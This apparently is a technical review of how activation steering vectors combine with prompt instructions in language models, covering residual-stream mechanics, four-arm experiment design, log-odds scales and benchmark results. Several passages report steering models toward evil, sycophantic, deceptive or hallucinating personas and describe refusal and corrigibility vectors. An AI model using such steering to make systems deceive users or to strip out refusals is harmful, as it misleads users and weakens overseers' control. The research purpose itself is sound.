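# Activation steering combined with prompt instructions: when the effects add, replace each other or conflict

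## Prompts, steering vectors and what it means for their effects to add

Activation steering controls a language model by changing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. Prompting changes only the text the model receives. A company that wants its assistant to refuse certain requests can write an instruction, add a "refusal" vector to the activations, or do both. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), leaves the model's parameters unchanged, takes little compute to run, and can be combined with prompting.

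When a developer combines a steering vector with a prompt instruction, the vector might contribute something the instruction does not, contribute nothing new, or weaken the instruction's effect. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs some knowledge of where each control enters the model, and a definition of "add" that still works when effects are measured in percentages.

### How a prompt reaches the output

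A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through many layers (GPT-3 has 96). The numbers the model computes for each token at each layer are called activations.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave what is now the standard description of this process. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. It does not overwrite what was there, so information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the sum, which in simplified form is:

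stream after layer ℓ = stream before layer ℓ + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token position separately, while attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head then adds a weighted mix of information from these positions to the current position's stream.

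A prompt affects the output only through the residual stream. When the model is about to produce the first word of a reply, the tokens of an instruction such as "refuse medical questions" lie earlier in the sequence. Attention heads copy information from those tokens and add it to the residual stream vector at the current position, which shifts the probabilities of the next token.

### How steering reaches the output

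Steering makes a contribution of this kind directly:

h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. The text stays the same, but every later layer works on the altered stream.

Both controls end up as additions to one vector, so their effects add at the chosen layer, where the stream holds whatever the prompt has put into it plus αv. This assumes that the steering has not already altered the tokens that carry the instruction. In later layers the effects may not add, because the MLPs apply non-linear functions, the attention weights depend on the stream, and normalisation steps rescale the vector before each component uses it. Adding the same αv can therefore have a large effect after one prompt and a small effect after another.

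The choice of token positions also matters. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment that added one at layer 40 at every token position. Adding the vector only after the prompt leaves the activations of the instruction's tokens unchanged, but adding it to the prompt as well changes what the attention heads later copy from the prompt.

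### Building a steering vector

An early method used a single pair of prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference while the model processed new text. With a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of continuations contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without it. Panickssery and colleagues objected that one pair gives a noisy vector, which does not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. Their own method, contrastive activation addition, averages over hundreds of pairs:

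1. Collect two-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other its opposite. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), one question tells the model that its developers want it to use more slang and asks whether it consents.
2. Make two copies of each question. End one with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the opposite letter, so that the copies differ by a single token.
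3. Run both copies through the model and record the residual stream at the answer letter.
4. Subtract the second record from the first and average over all the pairs. The result is v, and each layer has its own.
5. Add the vector at each layer in turn, with strengths of +1 and −1, and keep the layer where held-out questions show the largest effect. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat this was layer 13 or a neighbour; in the 13-billion version it was usually 14 or 15.
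6. Fix the layer and try a range of strengths, stopping short of the point where the text deteriorates.

In symbols, with D the set of questions p, c₊ and c₋ the two answers, and a the activations at the chosen layer:

v = (1/|D|) × Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

The whole construction took less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Averaging should cancel the subject matter of the individual questions and leave only what changes with the answer, but it succeeds only in part. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) argues that mean-difference vectors still mix several concepts in one direction. A refusal vector might also carry some formality or caution, and a prompt could reinforce one of these concepts while working against another.

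There is no single agreed method for building a steering vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors built from the prompt alone, from the prompt and answer together, and from the answer alone, and also varies which token's activations are used. Two teams that each report on "a refusal vector" may therefore have used rather different vectors.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out the effect of the steering strength α in a simplified model and checked the predictions on eleven language models. As α increases, the share of outputs that show the target concept mostly follows an S-curve, changing little at first, then rising steeply, then levelling off. General prediction error grows roughly with α² near zero, so even mild steering reduces quality somewhat. They also proved that, in a standard transformer, the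 output tends to a distribution determined by the vector alone as α becomes very large, so at that extreme the prompt and vector have no joint effect to study. They suggest first finding the largest strength at which the output has not yet degenerated or stopped depending on the prompt, then choosing the strength below that limit that most increases the target behaviour while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed bound.

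### Four arms and a choice of scale

The factorial trial is a standard design in medicine for testing two treatments at once. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) describes its simplest form, in which patients receive treatment A, treatment B, both or neither. For a prompt and a steering vector, the four arms are prompt only, vector only, both and neither. All four are necessary, because a study that compares only the prompt with the prompt plus the vector can show that the vector helps on top of the prompt, but not whether the vector would have done more or less without it.

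The interaction is the difference between the result in the "both" arm and the result expected from adding the separate effects to the baseline. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies this definition to three prompt features, calculating the interaction by subtracting the baseline and each feature's separate effect from the measured outcome.

Effects measured in percentage points can add up to an impossible total. Suppose a model shows a behaviour 50% of the time, and the prompt alone and the vector alone each raise this to 80%. Each adds 30 percentage points, so simple addition predicts 110% for the two together. Any real result will fall short of that because a rate can't exceed 100%, regardless of how the model works.

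Adding effects in log-odds avoids the 100% ceiling. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at 50% and about 1.39 at 80%. Two effects of that size sum to about 2.77, which converts back to a probability of about 94%. In plain odds, each control multiplies the starting odds of 1:1 by four, so the two together give 16:1. The table shows the combined result if effects add on each of three common scales, for this case and for one with a lower starting point.

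| Scale | Neither 50%, each alone 80% | Neither 10%, each alone 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points (add the differences) | 110%, impossible | 50% |
| Ratios (multiply the relative increases) | 128%, impossible | 90% |
| Log-odds (add the shifts) | 94% | 62% |

If both controls together produced 55% in the right-hand column, their combined effect would be more than additive in percentage points but less than additive in log-odds. Both descriptions would be correct. Walter and Belo point out that the absence of interaction on one scale implies its presence on another, so saying that a prompt and a vector "add" is meaningful only if the scale is specified.

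Log-odds have no ceiling, and they are also the scale on which the simplest account predicts that effects add. A model's last step turns the final vector into one score per token, and the log-odds between two possible answers are the difference between their scores. If that last step were the whole model, adding αv would shift the difference by an amount proportional to α, regardless of the prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives the same rule, that log-odds after steering equal log-odds before steering plus a constant times the strength. The derivation assumes that concepts correspond to nearly perpendicular directions in activation space, and it leaves out the later layers and normalisation steps that can make the relationship nonlinear in a real model. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, found across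 many models that the effects of small cues in a prompt add approximately in log-odds. A departure from additivity in log-odds may therefore reveal something about the model, while a departure in percentage points may only reflect the fact that percentages stop at 100.

### The possible outcomes

In the earlier case, where each control alone takes the behaviour from 50% to 80%, the effects are additive in log-odds if both together give 94%. A higher rate would be more than additive, which might happen if the instruction specifies the behaviour and the vector makes the model more likely to follow instructions.

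A result between 80% and 94% is less than additive. At exactly 80%, the second control adds nothing, so saturation is complete. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a less-than-additive effect for two cues in the same prompt. Across three models, the pair produced only about two-thirds of the sum of the cues' separate shifts.

Below 80% the controls are opposed, meaning that adding one undoes part of the other's effect even though both aim at the same goal. A developer can also give them opposite goals on purpose, and their effects can still add. If the prompt contributes +1.39 and the vector −1.39, an additive result is 0, or 50%. The controls interact only if the result is different, for instance if the behaviour stays at 75% because the vector loses most of its effect when the instruction is present.

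### Two senses of "substitute"

Writers on steering sometimes call a vector a substitute for a prompt, which can mean two things. It can mean that the vector alone achieves what the prompt alone achieves, so a developer could use the vector instead of the instruction and lose nothing. It can also mean that the vector helps less when the prompt is in place than it would alone. This second claim describes an interaction, which *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) defines as one intervention's effect depending on whether the other is also present.

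A vector can be able to replace a prompt without having less effect when the prompt is present, and the reverse is also possible. In the 50–80–80–94 case, the vector can replace the prompt, yet it raises the log-odds by the same amount with or without the prompt. Now suppose the prompt alone gives 90%, the vector alone 60%, and both together 90%. This vector can't replace the prompt, and it adds nothing when the prompt is present.

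Replacement and diminishing value also need different tests. The test for replacement compares the prompt-only and vector-only arms against the baseline, and the scale doesn't affect whether two rates are equal. The test for diminishing value needs all four arms and a stated scale. In the first example, the vector's effect falls from 30 percentage points alone to 14 after the prompt, but stays the same in log-odds.

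### Getting a trustworthy answer from four arms

Interactions are hard to measure because the estimate includes the noise from all four arms. With 50 yes-or-no replies per arm and rates near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for each rate and about 14 for the interaction. An experiment of that size can miss a large interaction or suggest one that does not exist. Kahan and colleagues advise researchers who want to detect an interaction in a trial to plan larger samples, and to report the estimate with its precision alongside the results for every group.

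Experiments on models have some advantages over trials on patients. The same question can go through all four arms, which removes much of the variation between questions. For multiple-choice tests, the experimenter can also use the model's probability for each answer instead of counting sampled replies, as Panickssery and colleagues did when they crossed their vectors with system prompts on Llama 2. The "neither" arm should run through the same code as the others. *From Behavior to Mechanism* describes doing this with the steering strength α set to zero and the model always choosing its most probable token, so that any difference between outputs comes from α.

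Averaging over questions can also make additive effects look like an interaction. For example, a model might show the behaviour 5% of the time on one question and 95% of the time on another, and two controls might each add exactly 2 to the log-odds on both questions. The average rate then rises from 50% to 64% with one control and to 87% with both. Someone who had only the averages would predict 75% with both controls if the effects added in log-odds, and would wrongly report a strong positive interaction. Computing the interaction separately for each question avoids this error.

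Experimenters often score free text on a scale such as 1 to 10. Like percentages, these scores have a ceiling, but they have no obvious counterpart to log-odds. If the prompt alone already produces a score of 9, the vector can add at most one point, however strong it is.

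## What a prompt does to a model's activations

A developer who adds a steering vector to the residual stream knows its size and direction in advance, but has to measure how an instruction changes the same stream. The shape of that change determines how much of it a steering vector can duplicate.

### Subtracting the instruction

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this contribution by subtraction:

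1. Add an instruction to a question, for example one to be sycophantic (to flatter the user and agree with them), and save the model's response.
2. Run the model over the instruction, the question and that response, recording the activations at each response token.
3. Run it over the question and the same response without the instruction, and record again.
4. Subtract the second record from the first, token by token.

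In symbols, with a the activations at a chosen layer and i a position in the response:

Δᵢ = aᵢ(instruction, question, response) − aᵢ(question, response)

Both runs use the same response because different words would produce different activations with or without an instruction. Any two sets of activations have a difference, so every prompt has a Δ and the equation predicts nothing by itself. The important question is whether Δ is simple enough to resemble a steering vector.

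Heyman and Vandeputte computed Δ in two ways. The accumulated version includes everything the instruction has contributed up to the chosen layer, while the local version includes only what that layer adds.

### Why a constant vector is a poor copy

Ordinary steering adds the same αv at every token. The accumulated Δ would take that form if two assumptions held:

- **Direction:** Δ lies along a single direction v at every token, so Δᵢ = cᵢ × v for some number cᵢ.
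- **Size:** Δ is equally large at every token, so cᵢ is a constant.

It is plausible that a prompt shifts activations along a single direction, since steering along single directions often works, but the size of the shift varies from token to token. In Llama-3.2-3B, instructions to be sycophantic changed the activations at layer 16 strongly on some tokens and barely on others, and the same was true of other traits and models. The large changes tended to fall on sentence markers and on points where the response could become more or less sycophantic. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* treats prompts and constant vectors as two ways of shifting the same belief about a concept. Even if that is right, a constant vector adds the same shift at every token, which a prompt does not.

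Attention offers a reason, since the amount that attention heads copy from the instruction changes with each word of the response.

The prompt's contribution also varies across layers. Some layers add almost nothing except on the first few tokens of the question, and they alternate with layers that add to a wider range of tokens. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that experimenters chose for steering was either the last one with a large local contribution or the one after it. A developer who searches for the best steering layer may therefore be finding the point where the prompt has made most of its contribution.

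### Prompt Steering Replacement

Heyman and Vandeputte kept the single direction and dropped the constant size. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), steers with

h′ = h + α × λ(h) × v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here λ is a small probe that sets the strength for each token. It takes a weighted sum of the token's activations, using learned weights w, adds a learned number b, and sets negative results to zero. Where λ is zero, the token gets no steering. The overall strength α still applies to every token. One version steers at a single layer and another at every layer, with a separate vector and probe for each layer.

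The experimenters trained PSR on responses that the model wrote with the instruction in place. For the persona and formatting tests below, they discarded responses that failed to show the target behaviour, and most of those with low coherence. PSR therefore learns from successful prompting, which could help it outperform the average prompt. The experimenters tried two training objectives. One minimises the mean squared error between the steered and prompted activations in the steered layer and all later ones. The other maximises the likelihood of the prompted response without comparing activations.

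The persona test covered three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) in three models. Because stronger steering reduces coherence, the table compares trait scores at the coherence level that prompting produced. All the steering methods except the first were trained by matching activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector, one layer, difference of means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
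| Constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vector, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The probe accounts for only part of the improvement over the older method in the first row. On Llama-3.2-3B, training a constant vector to match the prompted activations raised the score by 28.5 points, and the probe added another 9.4. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe added 24.6 points. With steering at every layer, the probe makes little difference, and the constant vector scores higher on the smallest model.

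Adding a constant steering vector at a layer moves that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than they are without steering. The gap shrinks in later layers, which suggests that the rest of the network partly corrects a shift applied to the wrong tokens. All-layer PSR came closest to the prompted activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, its activations from layer 10 onwards were closer to the prompted ones than those produced by a differently worded instruction for the same trait.

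Formatting instructions were harder to copy. Heyman and Vandeputte tested 12 types from IFEval, a benchmark in which a script checks whether a response obeys a rule such as writing in lower case. On Gemma-2-9B, the instruction produced 85.7% compliance, while single-layer PSR produced 66.1% when trained on likelihood and 47.5% when trained on activations. For several types of rule, training on activations barely reduced the error. A single direction is apparently not enough for those rules, so the first assumption fails for some instructions as well.

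Five of the 12 types also take an argument, such as the number of sections, which a single fixed vector cannot express. Without those five, all-layer PSR beat prompting on three of four models. On AxBench, which tests whether a model can work given concepts into its answers, it scored 1.120 out of 2 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.075 for prompting. According to the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method handles single instructions but not yet full system prompts.

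### A vector can approximate a prompt, but not the reverse exactly

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that almost surely no prompt can produce the same activations as steering. Prompts are strings of tokens, so they reach only a countable set of points in activation space. If a steering vector is added to one of these points, the result has zero probability of landing exactly on another. The proof covers vectors built from differences of means. Even a vector chosen to reproduce another prompt's activations at one token almost surely fails to reproduce them at the next.

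The theorem concerns exact equality and doesn't limit how close a prompt can come. Slightly different activations can produce the same text, so the proof doesn't establish Mishra and colleagues' broader conclusion that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour. It does imply that adding a vector to a prompted model creates internal states that no text would have produced exactly.

### The instruction and its copy together

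Heyman and Vandeputte also ran PSR with the formatting instruction in the prompt, which completes the four arms. The table gives compliance for single-layer PSR trained on likelihood. The last column is calculated from the other figures and shows what compliance would be if the effects of the instruction and PSR added in log-odds.

| Model | Neither | Instruction | PSR | Both | Both, if additive |
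|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9% | 72.5% | 62.8% | 89.8% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6% | 66.8% | 54.9% | 83.2% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 85.5% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4% | 85.7% | 66.1% | 93.1% | 99% |

The combination beat each control alone on every model, but its effect was always smaller than the sum of their separate effects. In log-odds, PSR's effect with the instruction present was between 30% and 48% of its effect alone. These rates are averages over different types of rule, which can distort an interaction, though the shortfall remains after dropping the five types that take arguments. Coherence also fell with the combination, from 81.5 to 75.5 on Mistral-7B but only from 94.8 to 94.6 on Gemma-2-9B.

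*DIAL* (2026) describes another method that learns token-specific steering from the prompted model. The training target is for the log-odds between any two possible next tokens to equal their value without the instruction plus α times the shift that the instruction causes. At α = 1 the target is the prompted model, and at α = 2 the shift is doubled. A small added network takes the instruction as a separate input and outputs a direction and a threshold at each token. The network changes the activations only if they fall short of the threshold.

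On the full IFEval test, this network at α = 1 raised Gemma-2-9B's score from 9.6% to 44.4% without the instruction in the prompt, but only from 72.8% to 76.9% with it. In log-odds, the gain with the instruction is about a tenth of the gain without it. The threshold may explain the difference, because the network makes no change when the instruction has already moved the activations far enough.

Exaggerating the instruction's effect worked about as well as adding this kind of steering. Classifier-free guidance does this by computing each next token with and without the instruction and enlarging the difference. At its best setting, guidance reached 78.0% on Gemma-2-9B, against 77.4% for the best combination of prompt and steering. The two were within two points of each other on five of six models, and guidance did better on the sixth. The steering may therefore have helped mainly by strengthening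 the instruction's existing effect. It did so with less computation, since guidance needs two passes through the model per token.

### Vectors from instructions and from examples

A vector that copies an instruction has little new to contribute, but a vector from a different kind of prompt might have more. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared two ways of specifying a task. One was an instruction, such as to map a country to its capital, and the other was a list of worked examples (Japan and Tokyo, Chile and Santiago). For about 50 simple tasks they extracted a "function vector" from each kind of prompt:

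1. Record each attention head's average output while the model performs the task correctly.
2. Give the model an uninformative prompt, such as examples with shuffled answers or unrelated text in place of the instruction. Substitute each head's recorded average in turn, and see how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Take the 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks and add up their averages for the task in question. The sum is the function vector, which the experimenters add to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model.

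In the best models, instruction vectors raised accuracy on questions without written instructions from below 20% to above 50%. With written instructions, the two main instruction-tuned models averaged 83% and 85%, so the vectors reproduced only part of the instructions' effect.

The two kinds of prompt relied on largely different attention heads, sharing seven of the top 20 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four of the top 20 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Adding both vectors worked better than adding either one alone in three of the four main models, which suggests that the vectors contained partly different information.

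As a control, Davidson and colleagues then added the same vector twice. In some models this did about as well as adding the two different vectors, or better, so part of the gain came from the size of the addition. Doubling was less competitive when they chose the best layer for each model, or when they tested a vector in the setting it didn't come from, so some of the benefit seems to come from combining different information. *Where Steering Signals Come From* provides similar evidence. In all three models it covers, prompts that contained both an instruction and examples yielded the most effective vectors when the experimenters read the activations just before the target behaviour.

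An experiment that combines a prompt with a steering vector also needs to test a stronger prompt alone and a stronger vector alone. Without these comparisons, the experimenter can't tell whether the second method added new information or only strengthened the effect of the first.

### Steering through attention

The methods so far mostly add vectors to the residual stream, whereas an instruction reaches later tokens through attention. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prompt–Activation Duality* that this difference matters in long conversations. A model stores the attention keys and values of past tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Under ordinary steering, the model computes these entries from altered activations and reuses them for every later token, while the vector continues to act on new tokens too. The disturbance accumulates, and the text becomes less coherent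 from turn to turn. Prompting alone stayed stable in the same test, so conversation length could not be the whole cause.

Gated Cropped Attention-Delta steering (GCAD) takes its signal from what a system prompt contributes to the output of self-attention. It applies that signal at the attention stage, and a gate sets how strongly it applies to each token. In persona tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the average drift in coherence was −18.6 with standard steering and −1.9 with GCAD. Trait expression at the tenth turn was 78.0% with standard steering and 93.1% with GCAD.

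A 20-turn test complicates this explanation. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept. With contrastive activation addition, the share fell from 36% at the first turn to 10% at the last, in line with the contamination account. But the share also fell with the system prompt, from 91% to 71%, and with a cleaner steering vector it fell only from 93% to 80%.

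That vector still went into the residual stream at a single layer, but Xenos and colleagues had removed from it the components along which other concepts, such as shared topic or style, varied more than the target. Much of the damage in long conversations may therefore come from unwanted content in the vector, not only from where it enters the model. The two tests also used different models and targets, which may also explain why prompting was stable in one and faded in the other.

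### What to expect from combining the two controls

A vector whose effect is similar to an instruction's should raise the log-odds of the behavior less when the instruction is present, but it should still help where the prompt often fails. In *DIAL*'s persona tests, for example, prompting gave Qwen2.5-7B a trait score of 77.0, and adding steering at α = 2 raised it to 89.6. A vector that carries different information from the instruction should come closer to adding its full effect. The function-vector results from Davidson and colleagues suggest this, though they combined two vectors rather than a vector and a written prompt.

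The best steering strength (α) should also be lower when the prompt contains the instruction. On IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B did best at α = 2 with steering alone. With the instruction in the prompt, compliance was 73.6% without steering, 78.0% at α = 0.5 and 71.2% at α = 2. A developer who tunes α without the instruction and then adds it is therefore likely to oversteer.

Constant vectors also act on tokens that the instruction would have left almost untouched. If the instruction already produces most of the behaviour, the extra change on those tokens may make the output less coherent and add little to the behaviour. Token-specific steering should reduce this risk, although the results with all-layer constant vectors show that a network can sometimes stay coherent despite the extra change.

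The relative effects of the prompt and the vector may also change during a conversation. If the system prompt's effect fades while a clean vector keeps its effect, the vector will contribute more at the twentieth turn than at the first, and a four-arm test on single replies would underestimate its value. The same test would overestimate the value of a vector that degrades the text as the cache fills.

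## Replacing an instruction with a steering vector

A developer might want to replace an instruction with a steering vector, perhaps to shorten the prompt or because users keep persuading the model to ignore the instruction. A test of replacement doesn't need a condition that combines the two, so many more experiments are relevant to it than to the joint effect. Choosing which outcomes the vector and the instruction must match on is harder, because a steered model can show as much of the target behaviour as an instructed one and still give worse answers to the user's question.

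### How AxBench scores a steered reply

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark that many later comparisons use. In its steering test, a model has to answer an ordinary request while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. There are 500 concepts for each model and layer. A second language model reads each reply and gives it 0, 1 or 2 on three counts:

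- **Concept:** how well the reply incorporates the concept.
- **Instruct:** how closely the reply relates to the request.
- **Fluency:** how fluent the reply is.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which also runs from 0 to 2:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruct + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, even though their ordinary average is 1.33. A model that talks about the bridge but ignores the request therefore scores 0, and so does an unsteered model that never mentions the bridge.

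To test prompting, the experimenters have a language model write an instruction for the concept and place it before the request. To test the vector, they collect replies to ten requests at 14 steering strengths, use five of the requests to pick the best strength, and report the score on the other five. This favors the vector, because they tune its strength for each concept but don't revise the prompt.

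The prompt averaged 0.894 across two sizes of Gemma-2, while a difference-of-means vector averaged 0.239. Raising the steering strength lowered the instruct score for every steering method, so more strength alone could not close the gap.

### Training the vector on preferences

Much of that gap came from how the experimenters had built the vectors. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained a vector with a new objective, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). Each training example has a request x, a plain response y and a response y_c that includes the concept. With the vector switched on at a randomly drawn positive strength, training widens this difference:

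Δ⁺ = β⁺ × (1/|y_c|) × log p(y_c | x, steered) − (1/|y|) × log p(y | x, steered)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and dividing by it keeps response length from deciding the comparison. The weight β⁺ is the larger of 1 and log p(y | x) − log p(y_c | x), computed in the unsteered model. It puts more weight on y_c when that model is unlikely to produce such a response, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. An earlier preference method kept the steered model close to the original one, and Wu and colleagues suspected that this constraint was too strong for changes of this kind.

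A second term, Δ⁻, swaps the roles of the two responses, so the plain one is preferred. It is computed after removing any positive component along the vector from the activations. The training loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ is the logistic function. Minimising it trains the same vector both to add the concept and to remove it.

The table compares the prompt with single-direction vectors, each applied at one layer. "Ordinary training" here means maximising the likelihood of the response that contains the concept.

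| Model and layer | Prompt | Vector, ordinary training | Vector, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 |

The RePS vector scores higher than the prompt only in the first row. In four of the other five rows it reaches 82% or 83% of the prompt's score, and this proportion hardly changes between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. Not all rows have comparable scores, because each Gemma-2 layer has its own list of concepts and the Gemma-3 models were tested on a smaller set with longer replies.

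### Newer scores, and what they leave out

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, got higher scores by steering only a few prompt tokens (in the main version, the first two and the last two) and none of the generated tokens. The vector influences the output mainly through the KV cache, as an instruction does. They trained the steering strength together with the direction, which removes the need to search for a strength afterwards.

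This vector scored 0.803 on Gemma-2-2B, against 0.698 for the prompt, and 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B, against 1.060. On Gemma-2-9B the prompt stayed ahead, 1.075 to 0.905. A single direction can therefore match or beat a written instruction on this benchmark, even in a fairly large model. (The all-layer version of Prompt Steering Replacement from Heyman and Vandeputte also beat the prompt on the 2B model, with 0.871 against 0.731 at layer 20, though it doesn't rely on a single direction.)

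AxBench doesn't check whether the answers are right, though. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench measures side effects only by instruction following and fluency. Bao and colleagues also tested their steered models on school mathematics problems, where the prompt was clearly better. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97.0% of the problems with no steering and 93.4% with a prompt telling it to include the concept. It solved 79.2% with the four-token vector and 6.9% with a vector on every token. The two Gemma models also scored below 11% with a vector on every token.

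The prompt was also better at getting the concept into the answers on these problems, which had prompts of around a thousand tokens. On Qwen2.5-32B, the prompt's steering score was 1.47, compared with 1.08 for the four-token vector. On Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 1.03 and 0.39. A vector that matches an instruction on short everyday requests may do much worse than the instruction in a long prompt.

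Other recent work on a different target agrees with the original AxBench ranking. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes steering seven instruction-tuned models to explain things by analogy, and prompting remained the strongest method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the combined quality score was 2.97 with neither the vector nor the prompt, 3.12 with the vector and 3.79 with the prompt, so the vector raised the score less than a fifth as much as the prompt did.

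### Dispositions and facts

The kind of behaviour matters as much as the training method. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared prompts and vectors on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt was a plain role instruction ("You are" followed by a description). To build each vector, they paired five prompts that encourage the behaviour and five that discourage it with 20 questions each, then took the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 15. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

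| Type of behaviour | Prompt | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misalignment, such as deception or sycophancy | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Character types, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can strengthen a disposition but cannot supply facts. Extraversion changes how a model says almost anything, so adding the same vector at every token is useful. Playing Marie Curie requires the model to mention specific facts, such as the discovery of radium, at the right moments.

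The model has learned these facts, because a prompt with little more than a name elicits them. The vector probably fails to retrieve them. Averaging over 20 questions keeps what the answers have in common, which is mostly manner, and loses the facts, which differ from one question to the next. An instruction leaves the name in the context, where attention can combine it with the user's question. Bas and Novak did not test this explanation directly, for example by giving the steered model a short biography to see whether the gap closes.

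The formatting results don't fit the division into dispositions and facts very well. Neither double spacing nor capital letters requires outside knowledge, yet vectors worked for double spacing and often did worse than the baseline for capital letters. Both tasks resemble the IFEval formatting rules that Prompt Steering Replacement could not reproduce with one direction.

The ratings in the table, including those where steering won on personality, measure only the behaviour and don't penalise replies for ignoring the question. Across all trials, steering lowered the average relevance of replies to 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models (the second was a GPT-4 model), and lowered coherence from about 88 to 49.3. Both fell steadily as the strength rose, so a carefully chosen strength might do less damage. But if Bas and Novak had used AxBench's harmonic mean, the vector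 might have lost on personality too. They also steered at only one layer of one model, and some of the weaker behaviours might respond better at another layer.

### Replacing an emotional writing task

Some prompts are meant to put the model in a state that affects its later answers. Psychologists do this to people by having them write about an emotional event before filling in a questionnaire, and some researchers now repeat such studies on "digital twins", language models that answer as a particular survey participant. Fan (2026) tried to replace the writing task with a steering vector in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*

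Llama-3.1-8B role-played 100 participants, each from a description of about 2,000 words. In one experiment, the priming prompt asked it to write about a time it felt sincerely grateful, and the control prompt asked it to write about its morning routine. In the other experiment, it wrote about an incident in which it either had or lacked control. The model then rated the target emotion, a closely related feeling, and a more distant attitude that priming was less likely to affect, all on seven-point scales.

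In the vector arms, the twins answered the questions without doing the writing first. Fan built each difference-of-means vector from about 500 priming and control texts written by human participants, and added it at layers 16 to 18 on every token, at four doses. One control arm used the same shortened questionnaire with no vector, and another applied the vector in the opposite direction at a strength of −2.5. Every twin went through every condition.

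| Condition | Gratitude | Elevation (feeling uplifted) | Sense of control | Fatigue | Usable replies out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control writing | 3.75 | 3.12 | 4.53 | 2.21 | 100 and 100 |
| Priming writing | 4.85 | 3.70 | 3.90 | 2.64 | 100 and 99 |
| No writing, no vector | 3.85 | 3.51 | 4.25 | 2.65 | 100 and 97 |
| Vector, 1.8 | 3.97 | 3.73 | 3.14 | 3.59 | 100 and 97 |
| Vector, 2.5 | 4.55 | 4.48 | 2.92 | 3.73 | 100 and 93 |
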